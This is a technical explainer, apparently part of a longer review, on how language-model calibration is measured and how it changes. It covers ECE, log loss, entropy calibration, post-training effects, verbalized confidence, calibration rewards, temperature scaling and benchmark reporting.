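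A model that is right 50% of the time at 57% confidence has the same ECE as model B, 0.07, but its calibration term is only 0.010 nats, compared with 0.053 for B. The two measures can also rank models in opposite orders. A model that is right 50% of the time at 60% confidence has a worse ECE than B (0.10) but a better calibration term (0.020 nats).

ECE also changes little between very high confidence and near certainty. Raising B's confidence from 99% to 99.9% increases its ECE only from 0.090 to 0.099, but increases the calibration term from 0.144 to 0.367 nats. The difference would matter to someone who skips a check when the model is 99.9% confident.

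At more moderate confidence, the problem is the opposite: perplexity hardly changes even when the gap between confidence and accuracy is large enough that users might notice it. For a model that is right half the time, a gap of one percentage point adds only 0.0002 nats to the log loss. This is why Ravanbakhsh and colleagues could find ECEs of up to 1.6 percentage points but barely reduce the log loss by correcting them.

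### Calibration on other prompts

A model that is well calibrated on held-out text may be poorly calibrated on the prompts people give it, because calibration is an average over a particular mix of cases. For example, a model might give every answer 70% confidence and be right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions. Its ECE would be 0 on a test with equal numbers of both, but 0.20 for a chemist who asked it only chemistry questions.

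Lower perplexity on the original mix doesn't rule this out. If chemistry questions are rare in the held-out text, they have little effect on the average, so a developer may miss both the error and any later increase in it. If the text contains no questions in that format, held-out perplexity doesn't measure the model's answers to them.

The difference can be large even for a familiar format. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues tested Qwen3 models with as few as 0.6 billion parameters on ordinary text and found ECEs below one percentage point. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) tested a model of the same size on multiple-choice questions, using the probabilities of the answer letters. The model's average confidence was 68%, but it got only 49% of the answers right, and its ECE was 18.2 percentage points. That gap between confidence and accuracy makes the calibration term at least 0.077 nats per question,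 which is larger than model B's.

Much of this overconfidence was specific to how the test presented the questions. The model's answer could change when the options were reordered, but its confidence from a single order did not reflect this. Averaging the probabilities over four orders improved accuracy and calibration. Compressing the model to 4 bits per parameter made calibration much worse, with an ECE of 0.332, because it got more answers wrong without becoming correspondingly less confident.

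## Does calibration survive when the model writes its own text or is trained further?

Base models are well calibrated when they predict the next token of real text, and often when they give short answers. But people mostly use models that write long passages and have been trained further after pretraining. Both differences can make calibration worse. Base models tend to become too uncertain when they write at length, while post-training more often makes models too confident.

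### Real text and generated text

To calculate perplexity, a program gives the model the real preceding text at every position. Suppose a held-out document reads "The capital of Australia is Canberra, which", and the model assigns "Sydney" a higher probability than "Canberra". The loss on that token is high, but the model still predicts "which" with "Canberra" in its context. A deployed model that writes "Sydney" has to continue from "Sydney", and after several such errors its context may be unlike anything in its training data.

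Perplexity can miss this kind of failure almost entirely, because it depends on how much probability a model gives to real text and hardly at all on what else the model would write. A model that wrote perfectly realistic text 37% of the time and strings of random tokens the other 63% would be useless for generating text. Yet it would give every real document at least 37% of the document's true probability, so its total loss on the document would be at most about 1 nat higher than a perfect model's (−ln 0.37 is about 1). Over 1,000 tokens, that raises perplexity by at most about 0.1%.

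### Entropy calibration

Braverman, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration, Entropy Rates, and Memory in Language Models*, proposed a check for this problem. They let a model write by drawing tokens at random from its own probabilities, and measure its average uncertainty as it writes, which is its entropy. The model is entropy calibrated if this equals its log loss on human text:

$$\underbrace{E_{\text{model's text}}\left[-\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right]}_{\text{entropy}}=\underbrace{E_{\text{human text}}\left[-\ln p(w_i\mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right]}_{\text{log loss}}$$

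The same comparison works for yes-or-no questions. Model A from the previous section is 70% confident in every answer, so its entropy is 0.611 nats, the same as its log loss. Model B is 97% confident in every answer, so its entropy is 0.135 nats, well below its log loss of 0.378, which means it is overconfident. Generated text tends to be repetitive when entropy is too low and incoherent when it is too high. Entropy and log loss are both averages, so they can match by chance in a model that is too confident in some places and too cautious in others.

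Braverman and colleagues tested four language models and found too much entropy in all of them. The figures in the table are perplexities, the exponentials of log loss and entropy.

| Model | Perplexity on real text | Perplexity on its own text |
|---|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM | 58.3 | 93.1 |
| CNN-LSTM | 29.8 | 49.4 |
| Transformer | 28.1 | 34.7 |
| GPT-2 | 23.7 | 61.2 |

The gap was widest for GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. The entropy rose as the generated text got longer.

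The team also proved that low perplexity does not rule this out. If a model's loss is within ε nats per token of the lowest possible, its entropy per token over a text of T tokens can differ from its log loss by up to about √(2εT) times the logarithm of the vocabulary size. With an ε of 0.001, a text of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, this limit is 15 nats per token. A uniform choice from that vocabulary has an entropy of only 10.8 nats, so the bound guarantees nothing. They showed that no better general guarantee is possible.

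### Do larger models drift less?

*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) measured the same gap in 19 base models from four families, with 410 million to 72 billion parameters. The models continued Wikipedia articles, short stories and solutions to programming problems, given the first 128 tokens of each. On human text, the loss per token stayed level or fell slightly as the text went on. In the models' own text, entropy kept rising, and on the articles and stories it rose about as fast in large models as in small ones.

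Cao and colleagues fitted a power law in which calibration error is proportional to model size raised to an exponent. A more negative exponent means calibration improves faster as models grow.

| Text | Llama 2 and Pythia | Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Predicted from word frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles | about 0 | about −0.13 | 0.09 |
| Short stories | about 0 | about −0.13 | −0.10 |
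| Program code | about −0.2 | about −0.35 | −0.33 |

With an exponent of −0.13, a model ten times as large has 26% less calibration error, and with −0.35 it has 55% less. At −0.10, reducing the error to a tenth would take ten billion times the scale.

The predictions in the last column come from a simple theory about rare words. If we rank the words in a collection by frequency, the word at rank i occurs with a frequency roughly proportional to 1/i^α. Cao and colleagues imagine a model that can continue sensibly after any word it saw at least twice in training, but that loses the thread for good once it writes a word it saw only once. If it trained on m words, its chance of writing such a word at any step is roughly proportional to

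$$m^{1/\alpha-1}$$

For the articles and stories, α is close to 1, so the exponent is close to 0. More training text makes some rare words familiar but introduces new ones almost as fast. Code has an α of 1.5, so a thousand times as much data would make derailing a tenth as likely.

The measured exponents are fairly close to the predicted ones, but three kinds of text are too few to establish the relationship. The theory also doesn't explain why the newer models improve faster. Cao and colleagues suspect that the developers of these models used cleaner and less varied text late in pretraining, but they can't check this because every family except Pythia keeps its training details secret.

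### The cost of removing unlikely tokens

Chatbots seldom drift into gibberish, partly because the programs that pick their tokens avoid unlikely ones. Top-p sampling, for example, keeps the most probable tokens that together make up a fixed share of the probability, such as 95%, and drops the rest. Lowering the temperature, a gentler method, divides the model's raw scores by a number below 1, which makes likely tokens more likely and unlikely ones less likely.

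Both methods reduce entropy, but they also make the model worse at predicting human text, which contains many unlikely words. If top-p sampling drops a token that a real document uses, the log loss on that document is infinite. Cao and colleagues tried temperatures from 0.95 down to 0.8 and found that lower temperatures reduced entropy and raised log loss. Entropy and log loss became equal at a similar temperature for small and large models, which may explain why people use about the same settings for models of both sizes.

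So the two kinds of calibration can conflict. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues found that a base model's next-token probabilities on real text are already close to the observed frequencies, so making them all more extreme by lowering the temperature worsens that calibration. But the same probabilities produce too much entropy when the model writes at length. Lowering the temperature fixes this but reduces variety, which is a problem for people who want many different attempts at a hard problem or varied synthetic training data.

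In theory, the trade-off is avoidable. Braverman and colleagues proved that raising the probability of every complete text to a suitable power, then rescaling, makes entropy equal log loss without increasing the loss. But the rescaling requires a sum over every possible text, which is far too large to compute. Cao and colleagues found a way to adjust one token at a time instead. Their method predicts each candidate's future entropy F, meaning the model's total uncertainty over the rest of the text if it chose that token. The new probability is proportional to

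$$p(w)^{1+\lambda}\,e^{-\lambda F(w)}$$

where λ is a number fitted separately at each position to minimise the log loss on human text. Lowering the temperature suppresses all unlikely tokens, including harmless ones. This adjustment mainly suppresses the tokens after which the model would lose the thread. Setting λ to 0 would leave the model's probabilities unchanged, so the best λ should not make the loss worse.

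Cao and colleagues proved that their method doesn't raise log loss and that it brings entropy as close to log loss as its predictions of future entropy allow. The proof assumes that a program can learn to make those predictions accurately. It also needs a separate predictor for every combination of position and vocabulary token, which means 100 million predictors for a 1,000-token text and a vocabulary of 100,000. The method can't be used in practice as it stands, but it shows that a model can write coherently without losing variety.

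### What post-training rewards

Instruction tuning also lowered entropy and raised log loss in the models that Cao and colleagues tested. Some of the largest models went from too uncertain to too confident, because their entropy fell below their log loss. The size of the effect varied a lot between model families.

Instruction tuning still minimises log loss, but on example responses instead of ordinary text. The model's probabilities move towards the frequencies in those examples, which may not match how often the model is right. If all the examples are confident, correct answers, the model may learn to answer confidently even when it is likely to be wrong.

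Preference training moves further away from frequencies. It uses pairs of responses, of which people preferred one. A common method, direct preference optimization (DPO), minimises

$$-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{r(\text{preferred})}{r(\text{rejected})}\right)$$

where r is a response's probability divided by its probability before this training, β is a fixed positive number, and σ is the S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. The loss keeps falling as the ratio grows, so the training pushes the preferred response towards certainty. Nothing in the formula depends on how often such responses are correct.

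Other developers first train a reward model to imitate human ratings, then use reinforcement learning to train the language model to write responses that the reward model rates highly. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* found that such reward models tend to give higher ratings to responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality, so a language model trained this way can get a better rating just by sounding surer.

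For reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, developers often use a simpler reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the best available evidence gives "yes" a 70% chance of being right. A model that answers "yes" with probability p has an expected reward of

$$0.7p+0.3(1-p)=0.3+0.4p$$

Suppose an answer is correct 70% of the time and the model gives it with probability p. The expected right-or-wrong reward is highest when p is 1, because this reward is equivalent to absolute error. Under log loss, the best p would be 0.7. Popular training methods limit how far a single update can move the probabilities, but Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) argue in *Know When You're Wrong* that repeated updates can still bring an answer with only a slight advantage close to certainty.

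This reward also encourages guessing, because "I don't know" scores the same as a wrong answer. Kalai and colleagues point out that most benchmarks have the same flaw. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) argues that calibration suffers because developers optimise accuracy and generally don't measure calibration.

Post-training also makes perplexity on web text an unfair measure of the model. On the web, an answer, another quiz question or an advertisement might follow the question "What is the capital of Australia?" Suppose an answer follows 30% of the time. A base model that gives an answer a probability of 30% has an expected loss of 0.611 nats on whether an answer comes next. A chat model that gives an answer a probability of 99% has an expected loss of 3.23 nats. Its perplexity is worse because it has learned to answer questions, as its developers wanted.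 A rise in web-text perplexity after post-training is therefore weak evidence of lost ability.

### Answer probabilities after post-training

The best-known measurement is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. On multiple-choice questions, the base model's ECE was 0.007, and it rose to 0.074 after post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprinted the report's plots to show that pretraining tends to produce calibration and that later training can undo it.

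It is less clear which stage of training harms calibration. Zhu and colleagues found in 2023 that instruction tuning made calibration worse, especially with longer tuning. They found that reinforcement learning from human feedback did not then make it significantly worse.

Xie and colleagues got nearly the opposite result with newer models. They first tested five open models on seven benchmarks. For multiple-choice tasks, they compared the probabilities of the permitted answers. For mathematics and open questions, they asked each model whether its own answer was correct and compared the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". The average ECE ranged from 0.111 for the 9-billion-parameter GLM-4 to 0.256 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3. Confidence was often close to 0 or 1, with few values in between. But GLM-4 had an ECE below 0.04 on three of the four multiple-choice tasks.

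They then trained the 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 further on these tasks in three ways, using the same data: supervised fine-tuning, which minimised log loss on correct answers; GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning; and DPO. The table includes AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one.

| Further training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
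|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| GRPO | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

This is good evidence that training on log loss can repair calibration, at least on the tasks it covers, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning causes miscalibration. The starting model had already been through reinforcement learning, and both GRPO and DPO lowered its ECE a little. Xie and colleagues attribute this to higher accuracy, which narrowed the gap between confidence and results without making confidence more informative.

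Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement with Zhu and colleagues. Xie's team trained the model on the same kinds of questions they tested it on, including questions about whether its own answers were right, so the training data contained the frequencies the model needed to learn. Zhu's team used general instruction data, which does not match the test questions in this way.

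The repair made a practical difference when Xie and colleagues let the model look up documents for trivia questions whenever its confidence fell below a chosen threshold. For the original model, raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions it looked up only from 25% to 31%, because few answers had intermediate confidence. After supervised fine-tuning, the same change increased the share from under 2% to 84%. At a threshold of 0.7, the model looked up 58% of the questions and gained 95% as much accuracy as it would have by looking up all of them.

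### Confidence in words

For a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. The model has usually settled on an answer during its reasoning, before it writes the final one, so the probability is high whether or not the answer is correct. Researchers therefore often ask the model to state its confidence instead.

Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with accuracy in 11 models from 2025 and earlier, including GPT-4o, o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic puzzles from a law school entrance test, but mostly underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. People show the same pattern, which can arise simply because confidence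 changes less than accuracy as questions get harder.

The LifeEval test varies difficulty without changing the kind of question. The model receives a person's sex and current age, predicts their age at death, and gives the probability that the prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. The true probability comes from US life tables. For the one-year range, the models gave an average probability of 34%, when the true figure was under 10%.

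Over the whole test, the five reasoning models had an average ECE of 0.037, compared with 0.150 for the six chat models. The reasoning models stated 53.5% confidence on average and had a 54.2% chance of being right, while the chat models stated 66.5% and had a 52.8% chance. Training with right-or-wrong rewards evidently doesn't always ruin the calibration of stated confidence. But LifeEval may suit reasoning models unusually well, because a model can work out the probability step by step from a rough knowledge of how lifespans vary, whereas it can't look up how often it makes mistakes in logic.

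A model that states its confidence poorly may still have the information to do better. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced overconfident statements to a small set of internal components that respond very little to whether the answer is correct. Changing ten of them greatly improved calibration. The models were all instruction-tuned, so post-training might have created or strengthened this bias, but the experiment did not test that. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a model to state calibrated confidence. Its accuracy did not fall, and it stated low confidence for most of its remaining errors. The paper concludes that the model already had a signal of its uncertainty and learned to express it more faithfully.

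### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If right-or-wrong rewards encourage overconfidence, developers can try changing the reward. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had a model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the usual reward:

$$\text{reward}=y-(q-y)^2$$

Here y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer receives a reward of 0.99 and a wrong one receives −0.81.

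If an answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

$$p^2-(q-p)^2$$

For any answer, the model maximizes its expected reward by stating a confidence of p, the probability that the answer is right. The expected reward is then p², so the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right.

Log loss wouldn't work in place of the Brier score, even though it is also a proper scoring rule. With natural logarithms, a model that had a 50% chance of being right and said so would have an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.693, or −0.193. It could get 0 by giving an answer it knew to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. The deliberately wrong answer would have the higher expected reward whenever the model's best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty is never more than 1.

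The new reward does little to correct moderate overconfidence. Model B, which is right 90% of the time at 97% confidence, would have an expected reward of 0.805. Perfect calibration would raise that only to 0.810, while one more percentage point of accuracy would raise it by almost four times as much.

Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5-7B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both paragraphs from two-thirds of the examples, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense.

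| Training | Accuracy on HotpotQA | ECE on HotpotQA | Accuracy on other sets | ECE on other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same, with a separate model judging confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The base model's stated confidence was very poorly calibrated, although Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models from the same family were well calibrated when they measured confidence by how often repeated answers agreed. Good calibration from pretraining evidently doesn't carry over to stated confidence.

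The Brier reward nearly eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA with little loss of accuracy. When the model was trained on mathematics problems, the Brier reward gave an ECE of 0.10 on mathematics, compared with 0.26 for the right-or-wrong reward, and accuracy was almost the same. Most of the benefit came from the reward itself. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence lowered its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

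The improvement carried over only partly to other questions. The ECE there was still 0.21, and a separate model judging the answers did almost as well. On unfamiliar questions, the trained model sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers, so its probabilities added up to more than 100%. Computing the reward also requires knowing whether each training answer is right, which is often impossible for advice or predictions about the distant future.

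Two papers from September 2026 identify another obstacle, which is that reinforcement learning can only reward the confidence numbers a model writes. A model that almost always writes "95%" will rarely write "40%", so it gets little chance to learn when "40%" would earn a higher reward. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) therefore adds supervised training before the reinforcement learning to teach the model to use a wide range of confidences, with targets based on its own sampled attempts. This improved calibration across 16 benchmarks and with several kinds of calibration reward.

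*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) found that even models trained with calibration rewards tend to write the same few confidence numbers for right and wrong answers. Its method, CREDO, reads confidence from the model as a continuous value instead of having the model write a number. Training can then calculate directly how to adjust that value, without relying on a score for each number the model writes. In tests on mathematics and programming, CREDO had better accuracy and calibration than the methods that used written confidence.

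## How are perplexity and calibration metrics combined in practice?

A developer who wants good predictions and reliable confidence needs several metrics, because perplexity can improve while confidence becomes less reliable, and an uninformative model can still score well on calibration.

### What each metric misses

A model that always outputs the base rate (how common an answer is overall) as its probability has an expected calibration error (ECE) of zero, even though its output doesn't depend on the question.

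*Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) compares nine ways of fine-tuning Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions. One of its tests is WinoGrande, in which a model chooses which of two options fits a gap in a sentence. After fine-tuning with a method called BLoB, the smallest model had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the nine, 0.016, but it was right 50.1% of the time, no better than guessing. Ordinary fine-tuning gave an accuracy of 57.4% and an ECE of 0.401. BLoB's failure is obvious from its log loss of 0.694 nats, because a model that always gives each option 50% has a loss of ln 2, or 0.693.

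Log loss doesn't distinguish a lack of information from overconfidence. In the two-model example, the calibrated Model A has the same log loss as Model B would have at 99.77% confidence. To lower its loss, Model A would need more information, while Model B would only need to be less confident.

Samplawski and colleagues' results on ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, include two models with similar log loss but very different calibration. Both have 8 billion parameters. The first, trained with ordinary fine-tuning, had a log loss of 0.833, and the second, trained with Laplace-LoRA, had 0.853. The first was right 91.2% of the time and was overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.079. The second was right 87.9% of the time and had an ECE of 0.429. It must have been far underconfident, because a model with that accuracy can't be overconfident by more than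 12.1 percentage points.

### Weaknesses of ECE

A model's ECE depends on how researchers group its answers by confidence. Many divide the confidence range from 0 to 1 into equal-width groups, often 15. Others put the same number of answers in each group. *h-calibration* (2025) reports several versions side by side, including one that corrects for bias and one that uses as many groups as possible while accuracy still rises from each group to the next. *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* (2021) reports that equal-width groups usually give a lower ECE than groups that adapt to the data. ECEs from two papers are therefore comparable only if both used the same grouping method.

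ECE also depends on the number of answers in each group. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives 20 answers with 80% confidence. By chance, the share of right answers will differ from 80% by 7 percentage points on average. If every group had a gap this size, the model's ECE would be about 0.07, the same as overconfident Model B's. With 2,000 answers in each group, it would be about 0.007. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists this dependence on sample size among ECE's weaknesses, along with groups that contain few answers or none.

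Larger groups reduce this noise, but errors inside them can cancel. *Calibration through the Lens of Interpretability* (2024) gives an example in which a model assigns a probability of 35% to half the cases in a group and 65% to the other half, when the true probability is 50% for all of them. The average prediction is 50%, so the measured ECE is zero, although every prediction is off by 15 points. *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) points out that a lower ECE may therefore mean only that more of the errors cancel out.

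Finer groups don't help if the opposite errors occur at the same stated confidence, as in the earlier example with history and chemistry questions. In that case, only measuring each subject separately reveals the problem.

*How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) notes that most papers calculate ECE from the model's top answer alone. Suppose a model gives three options probabilities of 60%, 39% and 1%, and they are right 60%, 20% and 20% of the time. Its top answer is perfectly calibrated, so its ECE is zero, but anyone who relied on the model to rule out the third option would be wrong one time in five. The log loss does reflect the error, at 1.42 nats compared with 0.95 for the correct probabilities. Checking each option separately doesn't fully replace checking the top answer. *Labels in Extremes* (2024) shows that a model can be calibrated on every option and still miscalibrated on its top answer,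 because the cases in which an option ranks first are not typical of all the cases in which it gets that probability.

ECE tends to shrink as accuracy rises, even if the model is as sure of its mistakes as before. On ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, Samplawski and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.168 for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 0.017 for one with 14 billion, both after ordinary fine-tuning. This tenfold drop in ECE accompanied a similar drop in the error rate, from 19.3% to 2.0%. If the gaps were all overconfidence, average confidence was about 97% in the small model and over 99% in the large one, so both were nearly certain of almost every answer.

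### Temperature scaling

If a model is consistently too confident or too cautious, a developer can often correct its probabilities without retraining it. Temperature scaling is the simplest way. It divides the raw scores by a number T, the temperature, which has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that they add up to 1:

$$p'_k=\frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

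A temperature above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme. Programs that generate text adjust the temperature to control variety. For calibration, the developer instead chooses the temperature that gives the lowest log loss on a set of labelled questions, and can use it to report confidence without changing how the model picks tokens.

For a yes-or-no question, scaling divides the logit, ln(p / (1 − p)), by T. Model B's 97% confidence corresponds to a logit of 3.476. Dividing by 1.58 gives 2.197, or 90% confidence. This matches B's accuracy, so no other temperature gives a lower log loss.

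| | Model A | Model B | Model B after scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 90% | 90% |
| Confidence | 70% | 97% | 90% |
| ECE | 0 | 0.07 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.210 | 0.095 | 0.090 |
| Log loss | 0.611 | 0.378 | 0.325 |

Before scaling, a developer had to choose between A's better calibration and B's better accuracy. Now B is at least as good as A on every measure. B's answers haven't changed, since temperature scaling never changes which option is most probable.

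The 0.053-nat drop in log loss equals B's calibration term, because that term is the largest reduction in loss that relabelling a model's outputs can achieve. Berta and colleagues therefore use the drop to estimate miscalibration. Unlike ECE, this estimate doesn't require grouping predictions, and it takes every option into account.

The estimate is usually too low because temperature scaling is only one way to adjust the model's probabilities and may leave some miscalibration. A more flexible adjustment can detect more of it but may fit noise in the sample, so the developer should measure the drop on questions that weren't used to fit the adjustment.

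In the ARC-Challenge experiment, Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on 299 questions and tested it on another 1,172. Temperature scaling reduced log loss from 0.833 to 0.277 and left accuracy at 91.2%. About two-thirds of the original loss therefore came from miscalibration, even though the ECE before scaling was only 0.079.

Berta and colleagues note that the log loss is a convex function of 1/T, so a search for the best temperature T can't get stuck in a false minimum. Their program repeatedly halves the search range and is fast enough to run after every pass through the training data. They therefore recommend choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss after temperature scaling. This avoids having to compromise between the calibration and refinement terms when they reach their minimums at different times.

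### When one temperature is not enough

Temperature scaling can't correct a model that favours one answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 60% on questions where "yes" is right only 40% of the time. Raising the temperature moves the probability towards 50% but never past it. Adding a second fitted number b, called an intercept, solves this:

$$\text{new logit}=\frac{\text{old logit}}{T}+b$$

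With T at 1 and b at −0.81, the 60% becomes 40%. Berta and colleagues show that even in their simple case of two overlapping clouds of points, an intercept is needed if one category is more common than the other. Matrix scaling is the equivalent for more than two options, and it calculates each new score from a weighted combination of all the old ones. Isotonic regression, another choice for yes-or-no questions, can change the probabilities in any way that keeps them in the same order. These methods can correct more kinds of error but need more labelled questions to avoid overfitting.

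None of them fixes the history and chemistry example. All the answers have 70% confidence, so any correction based on confidence alone gives them all the same new value. The developer would have to fit a separate correction for each subject and know which subject each new question belonged to.

A correction can also work less well when the questions change. In *Bayesian-LoRA*, Lin, Guan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on OpenBookQA's science questions, then tested it on MMLU questions about computer science, engineering, law and health. With temperature scaling, the ECE was 0.072 on OpenBookQA but between 0.161 and 0.227 on the four MMLU subjects. That was still much better than without scaling, when it was at least 0.342 on all four.

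Temperature scaling can make both calibration and log loss worse. With their largest WinoGrande training set, Samplawski and colleagues fitted the temperature on questions from a different part of the dataset than the test questions. Scaling raised the 1.7-billion-parameter model's ECE from 0.082 to 0.116 and its log loss from 0.650 to 0.694, evidently because the two sets of questions needed different temperatures.

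### A combined procedure

We can combine these measurements as follows:

1. Choose checkpoints by their log loss on held-out text, with separate figures for each domain and for the tokens that contain answers. An overall average can hide a serious decline in either.
2. Measure accuracy, log loss, Brier score and ECE on labelled questions. Compare them with the scores of a model that always states the base rate.
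3. Fit a recalibration on a separate set of labelled questions, starting with a single temperature.
4. Test the recalibrated model on a third set that played no part in the earlier steps. Then change the prompts, for example by rewording the questions, reordering the options or moving to another subject.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 after post-training and again after compression, since either can change how well confidence matches accuracy.

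The third set serves the same purpose as the test part of Goodman's three-way split, and the changed prompts test whether the correction still works on unfamiliar questions.

Comparing the log loss before and after recalibration shows what changed between two versions of a model.

| Log loss | Loss after recalibration | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Stays the same | Better calibration, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones |
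| Falls | Falls by the same amount | Better at telling them apart, with unchanged calibration |
| Rises | Falls | Better at telling them apart, but worse calibrated |
| Stays the same | Rises | Better calibrated, but less informative |

In the third case, a developer who looked only at log loss would reject the better model, although recalibration would have fixed it.

If log loss gets much worse while the Brier score hardly changes, the cause is probably a few wrong answers given with near certainty. When fitting a temperature for every checkpoint would be inconvenient, Berta and colleagues suggest choosing checkpoints by Brier score, because it reacts less strongly than log loss to sudden changes in calibration.

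### Joint reporting in fine-tuning research

Research on Bayesian fine-tuning has reported accuracy, ECE and log loss together for several years. Most of this work builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which keeps a model's original parameters fixed and trains a small number of new ones. Ordinary LoRA finds one value for each new parameter, while the Bayesian versions estimate a range of plausible values. Many of them average the model's predictions over several draws from that range, so the result is less confident when the predictions differ.

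*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) introduced Laplace-LoRA, which estimates the range of plausible parameter values after ordinary training from how sharply the loss curves around the final values. Samplawski and colleagues trace the field's standard set of tests to this paper. *BLoB* (2024) learns the range during training instead, while *Training-Free Bayesianization for Low-Rank Adapters of Large Language Models* (2024) adds suitable random noise to already trained parameters.

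The metrics often rank these methods differently. Lin and colleagues, who propose a method of their own called Bayesian-LoRA, got these results with Llama 2 on a small version of WinoGrande:

| Method | Accuracy | ECE | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary LoRA | 68.0% | 0.308 | 2.75 |
| Temperature scaling | 67.0% | 0.128 | 0.68 |
| Laplace-LoRA | 66.9% | 0.078 | 0.66 |
| BLoB | 69.1% | 0.094 | 0.63 |
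| Bayesian-LoRA | 70.9% | 0.049 | 0.79 |

Bayesian-LoRA has the best accuracy and ECE, but its log loss is worse than that of every method except ordinary LoRA. It is even above 0.69, the loss from always giving both options 50%. A few extremely confident mistakes could produce this pattern. If 1% of answers were wrong and the model gave the right option a probability of only one in a billion, they would add 0.2 nats to the log loss but at most about 0.01 to the ECE. (Temperature scaling can't change accuracy, so the one-point difference from ordinary LoRA presumably comes from separate training runs.)

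On ARC-Challenge, the disagreement went the other way. Temperature scaling had the best ECE, 0.046, compared with 0.092 for Bayesian-LoRA. But Bayesian-LoRA had lower log loss (0.77 compared with 0.90) and higher accuracy (68.9% compared with 64.9%).

Even on a single metric, two papers may rank the same methods differently. Lin and colleagues found a lower log loss on WinoGrande with BLoB than with Laplace-LoRA, but in the original BLoB paper, Laplace-LoRA had the lower loss, 0.61 compared with 0.65 for BLoB.

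Samplawski and colleagues also found a different best method for almost every metric when they tested the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on ARC-Challenge. Temperature scaling had the lowest ECE (0.028), BLoB the lowest log loss (0.258), and a related method called ScalaBL the best Brier score (0.119) and accuracy (92.2%). The three methods were so close that differences between random seeds could explain much of the order. They conclude that anyone who mainly wants a well-calibrated classifier should probably collect some labelled questions and use temperature scaling. Bayesian methods were more useful when the model had little training data or knew little about the subject. Most of them were also slower because they ran the whole model ten times for each answer.

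### Benchmarks and system cards

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult questions from many fields, made calibration a visible part of a major benchmark. The model gives an answer and states its confidence from 0% to 100%. Scale AI, one of the organisations behind the exam, lists accuracy on its leaderboard next to the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error:

$$\text{RMS error}=\sqrt{\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,(\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b)^2}$$

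This metric is like ECE but gives more weight to large gaps. For the earlier example with 100 yes-or-no questions, it is 0.059, while the ECE is 0.04.

When the exam came out in early 2025, most models had calibration errors above 70% because they got very few questions right but stated high confidence. For example, a model that is right 10% of the time and always 80% confident has an error of 70%. If its accuracy rose to 60% and its confidence stayed at 80%, the error would fall to 20%, even though its confidence would still be the same for right and wrong answers. Han, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *How Calibrated Are OpenAI’s o3 and o4-mini?*, reported much lower errors for those two reasoning models than for their predecessors. To interpret that drop, we also need to know how much accuracy rose.

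The exam's creators describe high calibration error as a sign of hallucination. Kalai and colleagues object that either can occur without the other. If a model always states 0% confidence, its calibration error is zero when it invents every answer and 100% when it gets every answer right.

The Brier score has a similar problem when it measures confidence in the model's own answer. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) used it to test fifteen models and one person. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was the most accurate, at 82.7%, but Claude Opus 4.6 had the best Brier score among the models, 0.103. The person answered only 70.5% of questions correctly but scored 0.105, placing in the top three. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25% confidence.

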